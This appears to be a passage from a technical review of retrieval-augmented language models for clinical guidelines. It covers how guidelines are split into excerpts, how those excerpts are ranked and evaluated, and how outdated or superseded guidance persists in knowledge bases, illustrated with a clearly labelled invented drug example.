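Excerpt lengths vary widely between systems. The 500-token excerpts in the cardiology system described earlier hold about 375 words each. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology* describes a system with excerpts of 500 characters, or about 80 words, which could easily separate a dose from its conditions. Its builders first merged three guidelines and a scientific statement into a single PDF, so unless they recorded the original titles separately, the file name attached to an excerpt would not identify its source. Sarvari and colleagues allow up to 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words. An excerpt that long usually keeps a dose with its conditions but may also contain doses for several other treatments.

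Lewis and colleagues split their NICE guidelines at the main headings. They divided any piece longer than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break, with an overlap of 50 tokens, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This turned 300 guidelines, averaging 9,611 words, into 10,195 excerpts. The right excerpt was among the first ten results for 99.1% of test questions. However, a language model had written each question from a single excerpt, so if a split had separated a dose from its exception, finding either half would have counted as a success.

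The worst option is to keep only the beginning of a document, which can happen when an embedding model has a length limit. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) compared cutting documents off at 512 tokens with dividing them into overlapping excerpts of that length. Using excerpts raised the share of questions for which the right document ranked first from 35.2% to 62.9% with one embedding model and from 32.2% to 60.6% with another.

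Several studies favour cutting by topic or section over cutting at a fixed length. Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, tested four methods on 30 questions about recovery after nose surgery:

- The baseline made excerpts of at most 1,000 characters, ending at a paragraph or sentence where possible.
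- The semantic method sorted all the sentences into six groups by their vocabulary.
- The proposition method used a language model to break each sentence into single statements and then grouped them.
- The adaptive method started a new excerpt when the topic changed or the length reached about 500 words, and added a short heading to each one.

Doctors rated 87% of the adaptive method's answers as accurate, compared with 50% of the baseline's. The other two methods scored in between. The system always retrieved five excerpts, so the adaptive method could give the model up to 2,500 words, about three times as many as the baseline. This may explain some of the gain. The proposition method also allowed about 500 words per excerpt but scored lower than the adaptive method, so length cannot explain all of it.

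Sorting sentences by vocabulary can separate a recommendation from the drug it applies to. For example, the dravolin dosing instruction "If eGFR is below 30, give 10 mg once daily" does not name the drug. Sorting could place it after a sentence about a different drug, and the model would then read it as the dose for that drug.

The study used a single reference document and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model Google has long since replaced. Other evidence supports its finding but is also limited. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* reports that cutting a textbook into fixed-length excerpts produced clipped phrases and leftover page headers. Retrieval succeeded for 8 of 10 questions with that method and for all 10 with cuts based on meaning, a difference that could be due to chance. In early experiments for *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline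 Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), a system with fixed-length excerpts did about as well as one with no documents.

Fixed-length excerpts can still be useful. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, all 14 models answered more exam questions correctly with the 500-token excerpts than without them, and the improvement was statistically significant for nine. GPT-4o rose from 80.9% to 84.9%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose by 32.6 percentage points to 57.5%. The system retrieved up to 15 excerpts for each question, so it could often have found both halves of a divided passage. The study did not test any other way of dividing the documents, so it can't show whether dividing them by section would have worked better.

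### One record for each recommendation

A builder can also store every recommendation as a separate record. Masimov and colleagues compared this with storing whole tables. Dividing the tables in the four guidelines they used raised the number of excerpts from 525 to 1,035, of which 547 were single recommendations. Each recommendation had its class (the ESC's term for strength) and level of evidence in separate fields. Ordinary software can copy these fields into an answer exactly, which prevents a model from changing "should be considered" to "is recommended".

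Dividing the tables did not clearly improve the system's checks. Across three runs, it caught 42 of the 59 confirmed errors whether or not the tables were divided, and 47 when it also limited the search to the right guideline and section. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, since only about 12% of the errors each version caught were caught in all three runs.

Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to create such records on a much larger scale. It extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and recorded each recommendation's strength, level of evidence, context, action and goal. Clinicians and medical students compared 1,160 of the records, from 106 documents, with the original text. Strength was the least accurate field, fully correct in 94.48% of cases. If the sample is typical, about 1,775 of the 32,155 records have a strength that is at least partly wrong.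 Some of these are statements like the committee comment on rehabilitation, because the reviewers scored every field as zero when a statement was not a core recommendation.

The recommendation text, context, action and goal were at least partly correct in about 96% to 97% of the records. But a partly correct record can still omit something serious. For dravolin, the context would be adults with acute gout and the action would be 40 mg twice daily for five days. The scheme has no separate field for a dose adjustment or an exception, so the model must put the rules on kidney disease and ciclosporin in another field or leave them out. If it leaves them out, the record might still earn half a point.

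The reviewers checked only what the model had extracted, so nobody knows how many recommendations it missed. The model found an average of 9.4 per document, while Masimov and colleagues found about 137 per guideline in selected sections. The comparison is rough because ESC guidelines are unusually long and Tan and colleagues included short documents on single procedures. Still, a builder should count the recommendations in a few guidelines by hand and compare the totals with the model's. The program also dropped any text beyond 128,000 tokens. This limit is about ten times the length of an average NICE guideline, so it probably affected few documents, but it would remove the appendices of a very long one.

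Storing the original wording with each record reduces the damage from missing fields, because the system can use the fields to search and then give the model the full text. A chatbot for guidelines at University College London Hospital shows clinicians the passages word for word, without writing an answer. Lewis and colleagues report that the chatbot found all the critical information in a test on only six short documents.

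## Indexing the excerpts and retrieving them

The system has to find the few excerpts or records in the knowledge base that answer a clinician's question. It ranks them by similarity of meaning, by shared words or by both, and passes the top few to the language model. The top-ranked excerpt can still give a dose meant for a different patient from the one the clinician is asking about.

### Ranking by meaning

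The embeddings introduced earlier, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, vary in length. *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a system with 1,536 numbers per excerpt, and the best model that Lewis and colleagues tested on NICE guidelines produces 2,048. The system compares a question's embedding, A, with an excerpt's, B:

cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

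A · B is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. ‖A‖ is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With only two numbers per list, a question at (3, 4) and an excerpt at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. An excerpt at (8, 6) also scores 0.96, because it points in the same direction as (4, 3) and dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction. An excerpt at (5, 0) scores 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60.

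Comparing a question with every excerpt is slow in a large collection. Some systems, including the one in *Unlocking Electronic Health Records*, use an approximate index to search only the areas most likely to contain close matches. This is much faster but can occasionally miss one.

### Ranking by words

BM25, the usual method for ranking by words, gives an excerpt points for each word it shares with the question:

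points = rarity × *f* × (*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* ÷ *M*))

rarity = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5))

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the excerpt, *L* is the excerpt's length and *M* is the average length. *N* is the number of excerpts in the index, and *n* is the number that contain the word. The builder chooses *k*, which limits the effect of repetition, and *b*, which sets the penalty for long excerpts.

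Rare words add the most to an excerpt's score. Among 10,000 excerpts, a drug name that appears in five has a rarity of 7.5, while the word "dose", if it appears in 2,000, has a rarity of 1.6. Repeating a word adds little. With *k* at 0.9, a word that appears ten times in an excerpt of average length adds only 1.7 times as many points as it would if it appeared once.

BM25 gives no points for synonyms, whereas embeddings can match "kidney disease" with "low eGFR".

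### A worked ranking

Suppose a doctor asks, "What dravolin dose treats gout if eGFR is 25?" Dravolin is the invented gout drug from the previous section. The similarities below are also invented. The BM25 points come from the formula, assuming that "gout" appears in 50 of the 10,000 excerpts, "eGFR" appears in 200, and all five excerpts have average length. Ranks are in brackets.

| Excerpt | Similarity | BM25 points | Combined score |
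|---|---|---|---|
| A. For acute gout in adults, the dravolin dose is 40 mg twice daily. | 0.86 (1) | 14.4 (1) | 0.03279 (1) |
| B. If eGFR is below 30, the dravolin dose is 10 mg once daily. | 0.81 (3) | 13.0 (2) | 0.03200 (2) |
| C. Many gout drugs build up in people with kidney disease. | 0.84 (2) | 5.3 (5) | 0.03151 (3) |
| D. Never combine dravolin with ciclosporin. | 0.74 (4) | 7.5 (3) | 0.03150 (4) |
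| E. A low eGFR affects the dose of many common drugs. | 0.70 (5) | 5.5 (4) | 0.03101 (5) |

Reciprocal rank fusion calculates the combined score by adding 1 ÷ (60 + rank) from each ranking, without using the rankings' own scores. Excerpt B, third in one ranking and second in the other, gets 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.03200.

If the system returns two excerpts and ranks by meaning alone, the model receives A and C, and the only dose they give is the full one. The combined ranking returns A and B, which include the right dose for this patient. Neither ranking returns D, which contains the ciclosporin warning. The patient may be taking ciclosporin, but the doctor didn't mention it, so D shares little with the question except the name of the drug the doctor asked about.

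Many systems then rerank only a shortlist, because rerankers are too slow to run on a whole collection. An embedding model processes the question and the excerpt separately, while a reranker processes them together and can relate an eGFR of 25 to "below 30". It might therefore move B to the top.

Lewis and colleagues compared these methods on 7,901 questions about NICE guidelines. Each question had one correct excerpt among 10,195.

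| Method | Correct excerpt ranked first | Correct excerpt in first ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Embeddings | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Both combined | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both combined, then reranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

Adding BM25 to the embeddings slightly lowered the share of correct excerpts ranked first, but it improved the worst rank of any correct excerpt from 251st to 185th. With BM25 alone, the worst rank was 9,908th.

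Better ranking sometimes improves answers only slightly. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, a small medical model answered 55.5% of 1,273 exam questions correctly without documents and 59.1% with an embedding search of textbooks. Rewriting the questions as search terms raised this to 60.0%, and reranking raised it to 60.5%, or six more questions. Adding BM25 to that set-up lowered it to 59.3%. The same model reached 59.7% without documents when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

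### How many excerpts to return

Returning few excerpts risks leaving out the one that matters, and returning many gives the model more irrelevant text. The textbook study reranked up to 150 excerpts and gave the model six of them, because much longer inputs seemed to lower accuracy.

Returning every excerpt above a fixed similarity score works poorly. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested this on an offline Android assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. A cutoff of 0.50 kept 90% of the excerpts that gave complete, specific advice, but these made up only 26% of everything it kept. Raising the cutoff to 0.60 increased that share to 41% but lost three-quarters of the excerpts with such advice.

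### Similar wording, different patient

Cosine similarity mostly reflects the topic and wording of two texts, so it can be high even when a one-word difference completely changes the clinical advice. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives the similarity of "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" as 0.80 to 0.96 in three embedding models. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reports 0.96 for two instructions that differ only in whether to "withhold" or "administer" a study drug when a participant has chest tightness.

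Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase can change nearly every word. Embeddings can therefore score the opposite instruction as more similar to the original than the paraphrase. They still carry some information about the difference. When Frias held the amount of shared wording equal, the two best models scored the paraphrase above the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, although the test used only ten pairs of each kind.

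The same weakness affects software that removes near-duplicates. In Frias's tests, a common filter of this type dropped, 20% to 90% of the time depending on the set-up, the document that disagreed. If two editions of a guideline differ only in a dose, such a filter may delete the current one.

Numbers are even harder for embedding models. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that were identical except for the number. On average, the models matched the question with the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 74% on one number format. The test sentences were about finance, but Deng and colleagues warn that models could also fail to distinguish blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110, which call for very different care.

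Similar errors occur with age groups and stages of care. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) gives the example of a question about how often to check a mother's blood pressure after birth, paired with an excerpt about checking it at prenatal visits. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), a paper on searching radiology reports, explains that general embedding models do not learn how much a difference in side of the body, severity or measurement matters clinically.

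The wording of a question also affects which excerpts are retrieved. In *MAM-AI*, a question about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea" retrieved a treatment section, and the answer named several drugs. When the question used the medical term "hyperemesis gravidarum", the system retrieved a definition, a student exercise and a general passage. The answer recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one, even though the treatment section was in the knowledge base.

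### Labels as filters

Builders can reduce these errors by labeling each excerpt with its population, country, date and document type. The system can then limit a search to, for example, British guidelines for children. A document-type label could also have excluded the student exercise.

Masimov and colleagues' cardiology system caught 47 of 59 errors instead of 42 when it searched only the right guideline and section. Filtering by guideline alone raised the number only to 43. The test data supplied the correct guideline and section for every question. In a clinic, the doctor would have to choose them or the software would have to guess, so the gain would probably be smaller.

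The index could not filter by label, so the system fetched the 100 closest excerpts and kept the first five with the right label. This can fail for a rare label, because the 100 may include none of the excerpts that have it.

Date labels can help when a question concerns a particular period. *MetaSyn* (2026) tested how well searches found the studies included in published reviews. Removing papers published after each review's search year improved the results, but the top 20 results still contained only 66% of the included studies on average, and more than half of the results were papers the review had not included.

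A wrong label can do more damage than a low similarity score, because a filter removes the excerpt however well it matches. If a child's dose is labeled "adult", it disappears from searches about children and appears in searches about adults. Errors also add up across labels. If each of four labels is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 81% of excerpts (0.95⁴) have all four right.

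Dates are easy to get wrong because software may copy the date of the file instead of the date of the content. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) found that the two dates matched in only about 59% of 15,142 patient documents, though a model extracted the content dates from the text and some mismatches may be its errors. Guideline files could have the same problem. If an issuer moves its PDFs to a new website in 2025, a 2012 guideline may get a 2025 date and pass a filter for recent advice.

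Labels for whole documents, like those in the collection Shen and colleagues built, can also be too broad. A guideline that covers both adults and children needs labels on each recommendation. If a label is missing or doubtful, the system can lower the excerpt's rank instead of excluding it.

### An expert evaluation of 200 questions

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how well retrieval works in medicine. GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the system used MedCPT, an embedding model trained on PubMed searches, to retrieve 16 passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502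 annotations of the answers.

The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements that a correct answer must include. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages were. The passages covered 33% of the required statements overall, 40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam questions. The long case descriptions in exam questions seem to make searching harder. These results are much worse than the worked example at the start assumed, which was that 62% of needed passages would reach the model.

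The models also used the retrieved passages poorly. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received, and 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. Llama cited 28% of the relevant ones, and 43% of those it cited were relevant. Llama added many references of its own, and the researchers could not verify 77% of them.

| Measure | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
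|---|---|---|
| Answers free of factual errors | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
| Correct statements | down 1.6 points | down 1.9 points |
| Answers with every required statement | down 2.5 points | down 2.5 points |
| Required statements included | down 0.4 points | down 5.4 points |

The six-point drop for GPT-4o is 12 of 200 answers, and experts agreed only moderately about factual errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The lack of an overall benefit from retrieval is clearer.

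When retrieval found the right passage and the model cited it, the share of required statements included in the answers rose from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama. When no passage supported a required statement, Llama included it 44.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% without retrieval. Irrelevant passages seem to have made Llama omit statements it would otherwise have included.

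Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies on five sets of exam questions. They trained a small model on the experts' judgments to filter out irrelevant passages. They also used the model's first answer as the new search query, which could backfire if that answer is wrong. The table gives Llama's accuracy when the system retrieved 32 passages.

| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | With filter | With rewriting | With both |
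|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

The largest reported gain is 12 points on MedMCQA, but plain retrieval with 32 passages accounts for 9.2 of them. The remedies made the most difference on MedQA, where plain retrieval had lowered the score. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, and nothing on the other three sets. These are the best results after trying six different numbers of passages, so a builder who must choose the number in advance should expect smaller gains.

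### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. Two studies from June 2026 still found little benefit from retrieval.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five open models, all now old, on ten sets of medical questions. Retrieval usually changed the scores by no more than one or two points. Passages from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site, helped about as much as passages from medical textbooks, which suggests that the models made little use of either. The exception was a question set based on PubMed papers, where searching PubMed clearly improved the answers.

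Ren tested Gemma 4, a newer model small enough to run on a phone, on 312 primary-care cases written by Kenyan nurses. Its answers included 33% of the key facts without retrieval and 28% with it. On a separate set of health questions, retrieval reduced performance more in bigger versions of the model. Another model scored the answers, but Ren had compared its scoring with physicians' judgments.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. They also mostly used questions that a well-trained model can answer from memory. Retrieval can help more when the answer depends on a particular document, as in the neurology test described earlier.

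### Results from small guideline collections

Systems that search only guidelines report much better retrieval than Kim and colleagues found.

| Test | What the system searched | Source of the queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | PubMed, Wikipedia, guidelines and textbooks | Patients and exam-style cases | At least one relevant passage in the first 16 for 69% of questions |
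| Lewis and colleagues | 10,195 excerpts from 300 NICE guidelines | A model, from the excerpts | Correct excerpt in the first ten for 99.1% |
| Ren, *mamaretrieval* | 63,650 excerpts from 87 documents on maternal health | A model, from the excerpts | 78% of the first three excerpts relevant |
| Ren, Kenyan cases | The same 63,650 excerpts | Nurses | 40% of the first three excerpts relevant |
| Masimov and colleagues | Up to 1,035 excerpts from four cardiology guidelines | Claims in a model's answers | 42 to 47 of 59 errors caught |

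The 99.1% for the NICE system is not comparable with the 22% from Kim and colleagues. Lewis and colleagues counted one excerpt per question as correct, so at most 10% of the first ten excerpts could be correct. The closest equivalent to the 99.1% in the study by Kim and colleagues is the 69% of questions with at least one relevant passage, which is still about 30 points lower.

Part of the gap must come from the collections, since a search of 300 guidelines from one issuer has far fewer near-matches to sort through than a search of PubMed and Wikipedia. The source of the questions probably matters more. A model that writes a question from an excerpt tends to reuse the excerpt's terms, and the excerpt is certain to contain the answer.

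Using the same collection and search method, Ren found that the share of relevant excerpts fell from 78% for questions that a model wrote to 40% for cases that nurses wrote. Gaps in the collection explain little of this difference, because when Ren pooled the top 20 results from seven search methods, 96.5% of the nurses' cases had at least one relevant excerpt.

The definition of "relevant" also affects the scores. For *mamaretrieval*, a model graded each excerpt from 0 to 6. An excerpt on the wrong topic or stage of care got 0, and others earned up to two points each for clinical content, specific instructions and the share of useful text. For a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid, an excerpt giving an exact substitute got 6, and one about encouraging women to take their tablets got 2. Ren counted grades of 3 or more as relevant. Only 70% of the questions had an excerpt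 graded 5 or higher among the first three retrieved.

A search can look worse than it is when the list of correct answers is incomplete. Ren first graded only the top ten results from three search methods, and a check showed that this missed about half of the relevant excerpts. The final version therefore uses the top 20 from six methods. The NICE test has a similar flaw, because it counts an excerpt as wrong even if it answers the question as well as the one the model started from.

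Masimov and colleagues counted the errors their system caught, not how often it found the right excerpt. The error count also depends on how well a model judges each claim. Their list of 59 errors contained only those that at least one of the four versions of their search had flagged, so the four versions together were certain to catch them all.

Builders should test retrieval with questions written by clinicians. Ren trained two rerankers for an earlier version of the assistant, which raised the share of relevant excerpts on the model-written questions from 49% to between 72% and 79%. On the nurses' cases, the share was 27% without a reranker and between 24% and 28% with one.

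## Outdated guidance that stays in the knowledge base

An excerpt can fit the patient exactly and still contain advice that its issuer has since changed. The wording of an outdated recommendation doesn't show that it has been replaced, and neither embeddings nor BM25 take a document's age into account. How often this happens depends on how quickly guidance goes out of date.

### How long guidance stays valid

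Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, examined 17 US government guidelines that were still in circulation. They surveyed 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched for new evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about the last one. They estimated that 10% of guidelines were outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and advised reassessing every guideline every three years.

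NICE guidelines have lasted about as long, with a median lifespan of five years. About 86% were still up to date three years after publication.

These figures treat each guideline as a whole, although its recommendations can become outdated at different rates. Researchers in Spain followed 113 individual recommendations from four national guidelines on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They searched the literature again, and experts judged which new studies could change the advice. The researchers counted a recommendation as outdated from the day the first such study appeared.

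| Years since the literature search | Still valid | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 22.2% |

Suppose a knowledge base holds equal numbers of recommendations aged one, two, three and four years. The outdated share is

(8.0 + 14.3 + 18.7 + 22.2) ÷ 4 = 15.8%,

or about 16%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 158 would need an update.

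Most of those 158 would probably not be dangerous. In the Spanish sample, two-thirds of the important new studies changed the certainty of the evidence, and only one recommendation, on drugs for depression, would have changed direction. The experts also often disagreed about which studies mattered, and four guidelines are a small sample for estimates about all of medicine. The 16% is best read as the share of recommendations that somebody should check.

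A guideline can also seem current when parts of it are outdated. The four Spanish guidelines had 249 recommendations, or about 62 each. If 8% are outdated after a year, a typical guideline has about five outdated recommendations by then, and about 14 after four years.

Guidance on a new disease can change much faster. *Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE guidelines between March 2020 and August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days. Advice on drugs lasted 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments. The study counted a recommendation as ended even when NICE only corrected a link or added a new analysis that left the advice unchanged, so these figures show how long the text stayed the same rather than how long the advice was right. NICE also withdrew many recommendations on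 how to organize services.

### What changes between versions

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 compare 379 pairs of older and newer guideline versions, and it found 1,709 changes that would matter to a clinician. The researchers collected them to test how models handle changed advice, but the changes also give an idea of which errors an old excerpt is likely to contain.

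| Kind of change | Number | Effect of retrieving only the old version |
|---|---|---|
| New recommendation | 541 (32%) | The answer leaves out the new advice |
| Diagnosis, monitoring or procedure | 417 (24%) | The patient may get an old test or technique |
| Dose, schedule or threshold | 268 (16%) | The answer gives an old number |
| Patients covered | 169 (10%) | The advice reaches too many patients or too few |
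| Strength or certainty | 149 (9%) | "Should" may appear where the panel now prefers "can consider" |
| Recommendation removed | 75 (4%) | The answer recommends something the panel has dropped |
| Recommendation replaced | 73 (4%) | The answer gives the old treatment |
| Other | 17 (1%) | Varies |

In nearly a third of cases, the old excerpt is incomplete rather than wrong. GPT-5 found no change that passed the checks in 71 of the 379 pairs, so an older edition may still be sound. But GPT-5 was told to report only clear changes and probably missed some.

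Removed recommendations are few but hard to deal with. If a panel drops a drug, the new edition may not mention it at all, so a search may return only the old recommendation. A changed dose is easier to catch because the search can also find the new dose.

### Why old versions persist

PubMed and journal sites keep old guidelines because they are part of the scientific record. Unlike a retracted paper, a guideline replaced by a new edition does not normally carry a warning. A builder therefore depends largely on the issuer to announce the change.

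Few organizations that issue guidelines have written rules for telling users what has changed. *Guideline organizations’ guidance documents paper 7* (Ghazal, Khabsa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public handbooks of 133 such organizations. Most (80%) covered some part of updating, but only 12% specified how to highlight changes, and 5% how to notify users. Only 12% used a fixed schedule for expiring guidelines. These percentages describe written policy, and some organizations may do more than their handbooks require.

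*Retiring a clinical guideline* (Larkin, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 handbooks for Ireland's national guideline programme. Fifteen covered how to decide whether to retire a guideline, but only seven covered how to announce the retirement or label or archive the old document. Expiry dates, where given, fell five to ten years after publication. Shekelle and colleagues estimate that half of all guidelines are outdated within six years, so a ten-year limit comes too late for many of them.

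The methods that Larkin and colleagues describe create different problems for a program that has already stored a copy.

| Issuer | What it does with a retired guideline | What the program can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Association of Scientific Medical Societies in Germany | Removes it from the website completely | The reason the page has gone |
| Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network | Removes the text and lists the title as "withdrawn", with a reason | The change to the list |
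| American College of Physicians | Treats it as invalid after five years or once an update appears, and keeps it in an "inactive" section | The five-year date, which can pass without any new document |
| Australia's NHMRC (draft policy) | Keeps it in a web archive with a notice inside the front cover | The notice, which is absent from excerpts of later pages |
| American Society for Radiation Oncology | Leaves it online and publishes a short article about its status | The article, which is a separate document |
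| US Preventive Services Task Force | Normally lists a dropped topic as "active" until at least five years after the original recommendation | The fact that nobody is maintaining the advice |

The Task Force's practice is the most likely to mislead a careful builder, because software that checked the official site every night would find the word "active" and report no problem.

The cardiology index described earlier could easily contain superseded advice. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes no filter by date or version for its guidelines, which go back to 2012. Those from 2018 or earlier were at least six years old by the end of 2024, and Shekelle and colleagues estimated that half of guidelines are outdated before that age. The paper does not report how many had newer versions. The index still raised the models'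 exam scores, but readers cannot tell from an overall score which wrong answers came from an old guideline.

A model with current knowledge can lose marks on a test whose answer key is outdated. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on current US cancer guidelines and then gave it an older test. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer, where the guideline had not changed, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the most common type of lung cancer, where it had changed a great deal. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the outdated answer key. That may be only part of the explanation, because two large commercial models scored above 80% on the same lung cancer questions, so either much of the key is still right or those models also give the old advice.

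### A bladder cancer drug that left the guideline

The European Association of Urology (EAU) revises its guideline on advanced bladder cancer every year. The April 2024 edition of *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (Witjes, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) included the advice "Consider antibody drug conjugate sacituzumab govitecan". An antibody-drug conjugate is an antibody that carries a cancer drug to the tumour. This weak recommendation appeared twice, for patients with different previous treatments, and the drug was also in a flowchart.

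The next edition, the EAU's *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2025), removed the recommendations because, according to its list of changes, the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug's US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval.

Suppose a knowledge base holds both editions, and a doctor asks whether to offer sacituzumab govitecan after chemotherapy. The 2024 recommendation names the drug and closely matches the question, while the 2025 recommendations have no matching entry. The search is therefore likely to rank the withdrawn advice first, even though the knowledge base includes the new edition.

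The list of changes names the drug and explains its removal. Builders who discard front matter or download only the recommendations would lose the one passage that answers the doctor's question. These lists are worth indexing as separate documents, with each entry linked to the recommendation it affects.

The 2025 edition also shows why a guideline's publication year is a poor measure of its age. *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (Van der Heijden, Bruins and colleagues, 2025) is dated March 2025, but its literature search ended ten months earlier, on 1 May 2024 (EAU, 2025). The Spanish lifespans start from the literature search, so a builder who counts from publication will underestimate every guideline's age.

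The EAU's newer edition, *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2026), adds a drug combination that European regulators approved in July 2025, and it reorganizes the whole guideline to follow the patient's path through care. Software that matched recommendations by section number would fail to find them in the new edition, or would link them to unrelated advice that now has the same number.

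### Rebuilding guideline lineages

A builder has to sort documents into lineages to find out which ones have successors. The largest published attempt is TempoMed-Traj, the set of 3,411 lineages that Guan and colleagues drew from PubMed Central. After the keyword search described earlier, they worked in three steps.

1. A language model read each guideline and looked for earlier guidance from the same organization on the same topic. It recorded the year, title, organization and PubMed number, with a reason for the match. For example, the American College of Rheumatology's 2025 lupus guideline cites the college's previous one, from 1999. This step produced 2,920 lineages.
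2. Software fetched PubMed's list of similar articles for each guideline, and a model judged whether any of them was an earlier version. Here the issuer could also be a closely related organization.
3. The researchers restored missing PubMed numbers and removed any lineage whose newest guideline was an older version in another lineage.

Citations were essential for finding earlier versions. In one group of 1,586 lineages, 1,505 had at least one earlier version that was not on the list of similar articles, so a builder who relied on that list alone would have missed those versions.

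The most serious possible error is for a lineage to lack the newest version of a guideline. Suppose a society published guidelines in free journals in 2012 and 2016 but put its 2024 edition only on its own website. The lineage would end in 2016, and a program that relied on it would label the 2016 advice as current. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their lineages are incomplete because they had full text only from PubMed Central. An advisor's builder should check the latest guideline in each lineage against the issuer's own list.

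Lineages can also contain documents that do not belong. A society may publish a full guideline, a short summary and a commentary on the same topic, and none of these replaces the others. Guan and colleagues' example of a typical lineage, with versions from 2012 to 2023, comes from Spain's societies of pathology and medical oncology, but the paper gives its topic as polycystic ovarian syndrome, a hormonal disorder. The error may be in the paper and not in the data, but a person would notice such a mismatch at once.

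Zeng and colleagues rechecked the links with GPT-5. They accepted a link only if they had positive evidence that the later document updated or replaced the earlier one. A similar title, the same organization and a later date were not enough. They excluded companion papers, parallel publications, related guidelines and commentaries, and searched for links that Guan and colleagues had missed. They ended up with 1,266 direct revisions, of which 379 had usable full text for both versions.

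The drop suggests that a builder should not delete documents based on an automatic lineage without a second check. It does not show that nearly two-thirds of the lineages were faulty, because a lineage can contain several links and the strict rule also excluded probable revisions. People did not check all 1,266 links, so GPT-5 may also have made errors.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it works well | Where it fails |
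|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Guidelines that nobody maintains | Advice that changes early or stays valid for decades |
| Newest version only | Recommendations that a panel has removed | Partial updates, and lineages that lack the newest version |
| Living guidelines | Topics where evidence changes quickly | Stored copies that nobody refreshes |
| Weighting by date | Collections with no version information | New documents with weaker evidence |
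| Links between versions | Partial updates and questions about past advice | Missing or wrong links |

Deleting documents at an expiry date is easy but removes much more good advice than bad, so the date is more useful as a reminder to check a document. In the example with recommendations aged one to four years, a three-year limit would delete the oldest quarter, 78% of which is still valid. The outdated share of the rest would be (8.0 + 14.3 + 18.7) ÷ 3 = 13.7%, only about two points lower than before. The American College of Physicians' five-year limit would remove nothing from this collection.

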